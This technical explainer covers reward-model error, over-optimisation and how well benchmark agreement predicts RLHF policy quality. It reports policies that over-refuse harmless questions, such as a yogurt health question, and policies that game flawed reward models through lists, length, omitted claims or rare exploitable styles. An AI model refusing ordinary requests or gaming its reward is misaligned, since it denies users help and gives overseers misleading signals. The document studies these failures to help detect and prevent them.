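Let R be the true reward, r the reward model and D the distribution of prompts and responses on which a team measures the error. The error is

error(r) = average of |r(x, y) − R(x, y)| / (highest R − lowest R), over D

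The favourable result applies if D gives every possible response some probability, however small. Then for every regret level L above 0, there is an error level ε above 0 such that

error(r) ≤ ε implies regret(π) < L

for every policy π that is optimal for r. A low enough error does guarantee a good policy.

The safe ε shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest response in D. Even if a language model gave each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of one half, a particular response of 100 tokens would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and no real test could measure an error that small.

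The unfavourable result starts from a fixed ε. Suppose that some bad policy has a regret of at least L and that

D(responses the bad policy gives) < ε

Then there is a reward model with an error below ε for which the bad policy is optimal. This model matches the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's responses, which all get the highest possible reward. Each of these scores can be wrong by at most the full range of R, and these responses make up less than ε of D, so the average error stays below ε. But the bad policy is optimal under this model because it gets the highest possible reward on every prompt.

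In a post summarising the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. It could give a harmful answer in many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. The training data will contain almost no answers in that style, so a reward model could score them highly with almost no increase in its test error. Collecting different data can't cover every style. If there are more than 100 harmful styles that share no responses, at least one must make up less than 1 percent of any dataset.

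These results concern errors in the scores, while an agreement rate is the share of pairs ordered correctly. But Fluri explains that the unfavourable results also apply to common training objectives based on comparisons.

Adding a KL penalty of strength β to the reward changes the numbers, but the problem remains. Under the penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to

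ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

A response with a starting probability of p becomes as likely as all the others together if it scores about β log(1/p) points above them. For a one-in-a-million response, that is 13.8β points. Because of the penalty, the reward model has to overrate the response by more for this to happen. But an error of that size on such a rare response adds only about p · β log(1/p) to the average error, or 0.000014β here, which shrinks towards zero as the response gets rarer. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed error and penalty, the policy can still have high regret if the starting model makes some bad responses improbable enough. They also prove that training lowers the regret if the error is small enough and the starting model isn't already the best policy under the penalty.

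This worst-case theorem shows that a harmful reward model with a low test error exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody yet knows how many real failures have this cause. A trained network is unlikely to be wrong only on one odd style. Its errors usually come from patterns in its training data, which a policy can also find and exploit.

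### A refusal to discuss yogurt

Lee, Cho and Park found such a pattern in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026). They trained policies based on LLaMA 2 7B to balance harmlessness against helpfulness, using a separate reward model for each, both trained on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?"

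The researchers then scored the same responses with reward models that had not been used in training. The harmlessness model used in training had given these refusals positive scores, while the new harmlessness model gave them negative scores. The problem affected every training method they compared, and the shared settings for reinforcement learning included a KL penalty. It did not appear on BeaverTails, a dataset whose prompts really are harmful, because refusing is the right response there.

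The likely cause is that people wrote many of Anthropic's harmlessness prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so annotators often preferred refusals. A reward model that learned to score refusals highly would do well on held-out pairs from the same data, which contain few innocent questions about food. A refusal does no harm, so a high harmlessness score isn't absurd in itself. But when most of a policy's reward comes from this score, training does little to favour answering any question over refusing it.

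The check needed no new training or human labels. It worked because the second reward model didn't make the same mistake. A disagreement between two reward models doesn't show which one is wrong, but here anyone who reads the refusal can tell.

### Limits on optimisation

The simplest precaution is to optimise less. In the example of the 1 percent flaw, a team that stopped at ten draws would keep most of the benefit. Knowing when to stop is hard, because the reward model's score doesn't show when the quality of the outputs has peaked. Only fresh human labels or some other trusted measure can show that.

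A KL penalty acts much like stopping early. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Weakening the penalty makes errors matter much more. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss from a faulty reward model grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with 1/β. If the reward model overrates one response by 1 point, the error multiplies that response's odds by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 0.2. With β at 0.2, a response that starts at 2 percent and scores 1 point above all the others ends up at about 75 percent.

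Their formulas also let a team check for over-optimisation before any training. The team can draw responses from the starting model, score them with both the reward model and a trusted measure, and weight each response by exp(r/β). The weighted average of the trusted scores estimates the quality of the best policy under that penalty. If this average falls as β gets smaller, the team has found where over-optimisation begins. The estimates typically need fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but more when β is small. A sample of that size will usually miss a flaw that appears in only one response in a million.

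Whether a KL penalty is enough depends on how likely extreme errors are. Light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, become exponentially rarer as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

Heavy-tailed errors are different, because enormous ones are rare but not exponentially rare. Suppose one response in a trillion gets a million undeserved points. A policy that gives such responses one time in 100,000 raises its average score by 10 points. Its divergence is only about 0.0002, so the penalty is tiny. The other 99,999 responses are no better than before, so the policy scores higher without having improved.

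Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The starting model was so unlikely to write these that producing the highest-scoring one 1 percent of the time would add 13.35 to the divergence and only about 0.02 to the average score. This type of failure therefore seems unlikely for those reward models. But the researchers doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and the example of the 1 percent flaw shows that a dependent error can do a lot of damage without enormous scores.

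Developers can also retrain the reward model on new labels as the policy changes. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning curve gives a total of

k · (d/k) · (α − γ log(d/k)) = d(α − γ log d) + γd log k

The last term, the benefit of retraining, grows with the logarithm of k, so going from one stage to two helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and γ stay the same at every stage. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which retraining also slowed over-optimisation, with each round helping less than the one before.

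### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that one overrates may get a low score from another. Suppose five reward models each independently overrate 1 percent of responses. All five will overrate the same response only once in ten billion, so a team that uses the lowest of the five scores is almost completely safe from overrating.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested such groups, called ensembles, in an experiment like Gao's. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and reversed 25 percent of the gold model's labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They combined the five scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores differed.

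In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, using the lowest score from several reward models prevented over-optimisation, as did penalising disagreement between them. Final quality was up to about 75 percent higher than with a single reward model when the labels were noisy, and about 30 percent higher when they had no noise. Averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation with noisy labels, because one very high score can raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

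In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, starting from five language models that differed only in the random seed of their original training. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. For summaries, the largest models agreed with 71.4 percent of the labels on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

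The reward models agreed much less under optimisation. When two models with different original training each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. In some of those cases, the two responses may have been equally good. But each model also scored its own pick clearly higher than models with different original training did, which suggests that it was partly picking responses it had overrated.

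Ensembles helped most when their members' initial training differed. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the unoptimised policy.

| Reward used in best-of-n sampling | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same original training | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different original training | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same labels, so it may have scored all three too highly. When the researchers used PaLM 2 as the judge instead, they saw more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning.

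Even the most varied ensembles of reward models failed when all their members had learned the same shortcut. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8 percent in the human-labelled data to roughly 50 percent. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. In training for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary that makes few claims has few errors. The reward models for that task had classified about 88 percent of held-out examples correctly.

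Reward models trained on the same data often generalise in the same wrong direction on unfamiliar responses, so their scores are similar and the ensemble's uncertainty appears low. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a version of this for averages. Averaging leaves shared errors in place, as majority voting among annotators does, and a policy can exploit such an error if it varies from response to response.

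Using several different language models as judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on mathematics using the verdicts of several models, without access to the correct answers. The reward was smoother than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, as had also happened with a single judge.

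## How well agreement has predicted results in experiments

A reward model can order nearly every test pair correctly and still produce a bad policy. Several teams have scored sets of reward models on test pairs, used each model to improve the same starting policy, and checked whether the models with the best scores produced the best policies. The correlations between test scores and policy quality range from 0.87 to below zero.

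### Ten reward models with reversed labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models from Llama 3 8B by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. (This is a different group from the one that studied persuasive wrong answers.) Each of the ten served in turn as the gold reward model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. The researchers measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench pairs and optimised Llama 3 8B against it, using best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty. Their measure of success was the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved:

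(gold score with the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score with the gold model − starting gold score)

A value of 1 means that the proxy's errors cost nothing, and 0 means that the policy didn't improve.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy was therefore informative, but a team that picked the most accurate proxy would often have missed the best policy. The researchers measured this by dividing one by the rank of the resulting policy and averaging the results. The average would be 1 if the most accurate proxy always gave the best policy, and about 0.31 if the team picked one of the nine proxies at random. It was 0.63 for best-of-n sampling and 0.52 for PPO.

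This design probably makes accuracy look more useful than it is. The ten reward models started from the same model and differed only in how many labels were wrong, a difference that accuracy measures well. Public reward models also differ in size, training data and bias towards features such as length.

Wen and colleagues also varied the test pairs to see which ones predicted the results best. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy was a better predictor when the test pairs used the same kind of prompt. Accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated at 0.61 with the gain on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on coding pairs correlated at 0.24. PPO showed no such pattern, perhaps because the policy trained on all the subjects at once. But the correlation with PPO results fell steadily as GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the test prompts.

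Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n sampling and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Part of the gain could come from having more responses in total, but when the researchers fixed that total, using fewer prompts with more responses each still generally worked better. When they instead fixed the number of simulated human comparisons, extra responses per prompt helped predict best-of-n results but not PPO results. Calibration error barely predicted results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

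### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by a team at Princeton, examines this second property. For a prompt x, let m(x) be the average score of the policy's responses. Then

reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − m(x))² over responses y drawn from the policy

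Reward variance is half the average squared difference in reward between two responses drawn independently from the policy. It is high when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the responses the policy is likely to write.

To see why low variance slows learning, consider how reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. On each prompt, it moves them in the direction

g = average of (r(x, y) − m(x)) · ∇log π(y | x)

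where ∇log π(y | x) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. Responses that score above average become more likely and those below become less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, every one of these pushes is close to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this exact:

length of g ≤ √(reward variance) · √(average of |∇log π(y | x)|²)

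The second factor doesn't depend on the reward model. A reward model with low variance therefore produces small steps, even if it ranks every response correctly.

The researchers proved that small first steps can't quickly lead to larger ones. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

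Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold but wouldn't solve the problem, because in practice the algorithm estimates g from a few responses per prompt, and larger scores amplify the noise in that estimate along with the signal. In preliminary trials, rescaling didn't change the pattern of results. The researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

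### A perfectly accurate reward model that taught slowly

The Princeton team tested the theory on Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, with a public reward model called ArmoRM standing in for human judgment. The team trained five reward models on ArmoRM's labels, using different mixtures of on-policy pairs and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from other language models. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores, which kept the responses in the same order but reduced the differences between their scores.

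| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on on-policy pairs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

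They then trained Pythia with each reward model for six passes over the prompts, using RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with those of other responses to the same prompt. True quality rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate compressed model than with less accurate ones. For about the first two passes, one of the trained reward models raised true quality more than ArmoRM, whose scores defined true quality. With longer training, the gains from the imperfect models levelled off sooner, and true quality could start to fall.

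After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including one built to be accurate but slow, so the negative correlations are weak evidence about ordinary reward models. The experiment shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that accuracy is usually uninformative.

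The first five rows matter more for a team choosing between real reward models. Of these five, the model trained without on-policy pairs had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs, 76.2 percent, and the lowest on Pythia's own responses, 58.7 percent. A team that tested only on UltraFeedback would have chosen it. In these experiments, reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs and low accuracy on Pythia's own responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause over-optimisation.

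High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough to ensure good results either. The team trained several policies with four public reward models. The model whose scores varied most on every policy's responses also produced the largest rise in its own scores. But it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise as much. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

The researchers state two limits on their argument. More accurate reward models are usually less prone to over-optimisation, so accuracy matters more as training continues. In best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because it picks the best response however small the margin.

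### Strong prediction for best-of-n, weak for PPO

*RewardBench 2* has the largest comparison of both uses. The benchmark contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70 percent of the prompts came from real conversations that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five areas, the reward model chooses among four responses, as described earlier. The sixth has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and a good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green.

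The researchers used each of 113 reward models to select among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B, an open language model, to prompts from seven standard tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the responses it selected was 0.87.

They also trained Tulu 3 8B with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced weaker policies, but all those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the average to around 60, and a higher score within that range made almost no difference.

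The exceptions were reward models that did not match the policy. Some started from Llama's instruction-tuned model instead of a Tulu model, and others were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. Several had top scores on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them were clearly worse. The mismatch in starting model harmed the policies most, and changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't remove the harm. The researchers advise teams to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on their own policy's model family, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

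Best-of-n results can also contradict a benchmark. In *PaTaRM*, Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of reward model on the same data. One kind scores a response directly, and the other writes criteria for the prompt, then grades the response against them. The direct models did better on RewardBench, scoring 86.3 against 84.3 at the smaller size and 89.9 against 87.2 at the larger. But the models that wrote criteria chose better responses in 18 of 20 best-of-8 comparisons. They also scored higher on RM-Bench, which varies style and correctness separately, so that benchmark would have predicted the best-of-8 result.

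### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

These experiments all measured quality automatically. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. Each of nine reward models scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to a prompt with one of the others, then trained Llama on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the better response in each pair. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes over six days, including votes on three unmodified Llama models.

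Four of the nine policies were rated no higher than the Llama model they had started from. The reward model's agreement with earlier Chatbot Arena votes best predicted a policy's rating, with a correlation of about 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. The table combines some of the ratings with RewardBench scores listed by Liu and colleagues and by Jian and colleagues.

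| Reward model | RewardBench | Rating of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2 27B) | 93.8 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | 92.5 | 1176 |
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | 90.4 | 1189 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 1173 |
| OffsetBias (Llama 3 8B) | 89.0 | 1200 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B unchanged) | – | 1178 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 9 points, so the small gaps between ratings could be due to chance. The correlation of 0.77 is also uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Much of the correlation probably comes from two models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which agreed most with the earlier votes (66.6 and 64.6 percent) and produced the two best policies.

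A reward model's agreement in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average agreement did, with correlations of up to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. They had thousands of votes in most categories, but with 100 pairs per subject, as in the invented example, the lowest rate could be low by chance.

The researchers also used each reward model to rank 20 language models and compared the ranking with the public leaderboard. How closely the two matched was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the trained policy. A reward model can rank language models correctly as long as its errors cancel out over many prompts, but training uses the individual comparisons.

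*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues) also found that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised policies.

### Results since then

Experiments from late 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that benchmark scores are a rough guide to how well a reward model will train a policy. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but a higher score didn't always give a better policy. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model raised scores largely by making responses longer. A 72-billion-parameter one kept the length much more stable and gave better results.

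*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models that pick the better of two responses and write an explanation. Their accuracy was almost equal on three benchmarks: 74.1 and 74.7 percent on the first, 87.9 and 88.5 percent on the second, and 65.2 and 65.1 percent on the third. The researchers then used each model to train a separate copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

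One of the models may have failed because it more often chose the right answer for the wrong reasons. On the RewardBench 2 pairs that each model got right, the written explanations failed to match a reference explanation 36.7 percent of the time for the model that failed and 20.1 percent for the one that worked. For example, a judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic answer, but only because it contains bullet points, and a policy trained with that judge can learn to write bullet points. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the match, so the measure depends on Gemini's judgments. The measure also can't be used on reward models that output only a number.

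*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result consistent with the theory of reward variance. An 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed test, but during training it gave nearly the same reward to every response in a group. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge gave more varied rewards, and the policy trained with it performed best. The researchers examined only eight groups of four responses, late in training. By then, the policy trained with the larger judge might already have learned to earn high rewards every time, so the nearly equal rewards could be a result of training rather than the cause of the weaker policy.

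*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that on-policy data mattered. Judges trained on responses from other language models improved on validation data of the same kind, but did not improve the policy they were meant to train. This seems to conflict with a result from Wen and colleagues. When they tested reward models on the policy's own responses, the correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and with PPO results it rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. But the other responses in their tests came mostly from capable chat models, which may have resembled the policy's own. UltraFeedback's responses differ much more from Pythia's.

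### Errors that do no harm

In a larger follow-up experiment, the Princeton group trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*). The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in true quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

One explanation for the weak link between agreement and results is that some reward model errors don't matter, and some even help. If a reward model ranks a bad response above a good one, but both score below the policy's current average, training generally won't make the bad one more likely. An error on a very improbable response also has little effect in a short training run, because the policy rarely writes it. The theorem behind this requires the response's starting probability to be exponentially smaller for longer training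 runs, so it doesn't rule out harm from rare flaws under heavy optimisation.

An error can help when it lowers the score of a mediocre response. Suppose a policy gives the best response with probability 0.01, a mediocre one with probability 0.10 and bad ones otherwise, and that their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.80. In the simplified policy that the researchers analyse, the push on each response is its probability times its distance above the average:

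best response: 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018

mediocre response: 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.160

The mediocre response gets a push nearly nine times as strong. The policy soon produces that response almost every time, and then takes a very long time to find the best one. A less accurate reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would avoid this delay.

Shang and colleagues propose a modified accuracy that counts a wrong ordering as an error only if the worse response also scores above the policy's average for that prompt. It usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

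### Why the results differ

| Work | Reward models | Method | Measure of quality | Correlation with the score on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | 113 | Best-of-16 | Standard tests | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Gold reward model | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward model | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Human votes | About 0.77 for agreement with votes, negative for RewardBench |
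| Shang and colleagues | 13 | RLOO | Gold reward model | Below 0.4 |

The optimisation method explains part of the difference. Best-of-n sampling draws every response from the unchanged policy and uses only the order of the scores, which is also what accuracy measures. DPO, as Frick and colleagues used it, also depends only on the order. PPO and RLOO also use how far apart the scores are, and they keep changing the policy, so the reward model must score responses less and less like those in the accuracy test.

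The range of reward models matters as much. The correlation is high when a comparison includes very bad and very good models, because almost any test can tell them apart. If the correlation is 0.87 over a wide range, it falls to about 0.51 among candidates whose scores vary a third as much, assuming the relationship is linear and the scatter around it stays the same. With a fifth of the variation, it is about 0.33. Teams usually choose between reward models with similar scores, so the lower figures are more relevant to them.

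The studies also measure quality differently, and a gold reward model may share its proxies' weaknesses. Frick and colleagues used real votes, but both the test pairs and the final ratings came from users of the same website. Their result shows that agreement with a group of people can predict what that group will like. It is weaker evidence about whether the policies gave more correct answers.

### Stronger tests for the invented team

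The hypothetical team has used 3,000 labels, 600 of them in the test that gave 90 percent agreement. It could learn more about how the reward model will perform by running further tests on the same 200 prompts.

The first check requires no labels. The team draws eight responses to each of the 200 prompts from the policy it plans to train, scores all 1,600 responses and calculates the reward variance for each prompt. If the eight scores are nearly equal for most prompts, reinforcement learning will probably be slow. To compare two reward models this way, the team must put their scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on one fixed, varied set of responses.

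Next, the team can have annotators compare on-policy pairs. Collecting two independent labels for one pair per prompt takes 400 labels. The second label is worth paying for because responses from one policy are often close in quality, so annotators will disagree more than they did on the original test. If they agree with each other on 70 percent of these pairs, the highest agreement a reward model could expect with single labels is between 70 and 82 percent. A model that matches 75 percent of the labels would then be doing fairly well, even though its agreement has fallen from 90 percent.

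Choosing the best of several responses is harder than ordering two. Annotators can find the best of four in a knockout tournament with two first-round comparisons and a final. That takes three labels per prompt, or 600 in all, the same as the original test. The team then checks how often the reward model gives the winner its highest score. Guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. But if annotators pick the better response in 75 percent of comparisons, the truly best response wins both rounds only 56 percent of the time, so even a perfect reward model would score about that. For mathematics or code, a program can check the answers instead, which requires no human labels. Frick and colleagues did this with 32 responses per prompt.

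A team can detect over-optimisation by having people judge a best-of-n curve. The team draws 64 responses to each prompt and records which one the reward model would pick from the first 1, 4, 16 and all 64. Annotators then compare each pick with the next, without knowing which is which. The two picks will be the same response on about a quarter of the prompts, and these need no label, so each step takes about 150 labels and the whole curve about 450. If people prefer the pick from 16 to the pick from 4, but not the pick from 64 to the pick from 16, the team should stop at around 16.

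Even with 64 responses, the optimisation is mild compared with a long reinforcement learning run. If the team plans such a run, it should also compare the trained policy with the starting one at least once midway and once at the end. With one comparison per prompt, these two checks take 400 labels.

| Test | Labels | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0 | Not a comparison with people |
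| On-policy pairs, two labels each | 400 | 4 to 6 points |
| Best of four | 600 | About 7 points |
| Best-of-n curve up to 64 | 450 | About 8 points per step |
| Trained policy against the starting one, twice | 400 | About 7 points each time |

Together, the tests take 1,850 labels, about 60 percent of the number the team has already used. A team that will use only best-of-n sampling can skip the last test and the reward variance measurement. If the team can run only one test before reinforcement learning, comparing the trained and starting policies is the most direct, though it also requires enough computing power for a training run. Mistakes that the annotators share can affect all these labels, so experts should provide some of the labels.
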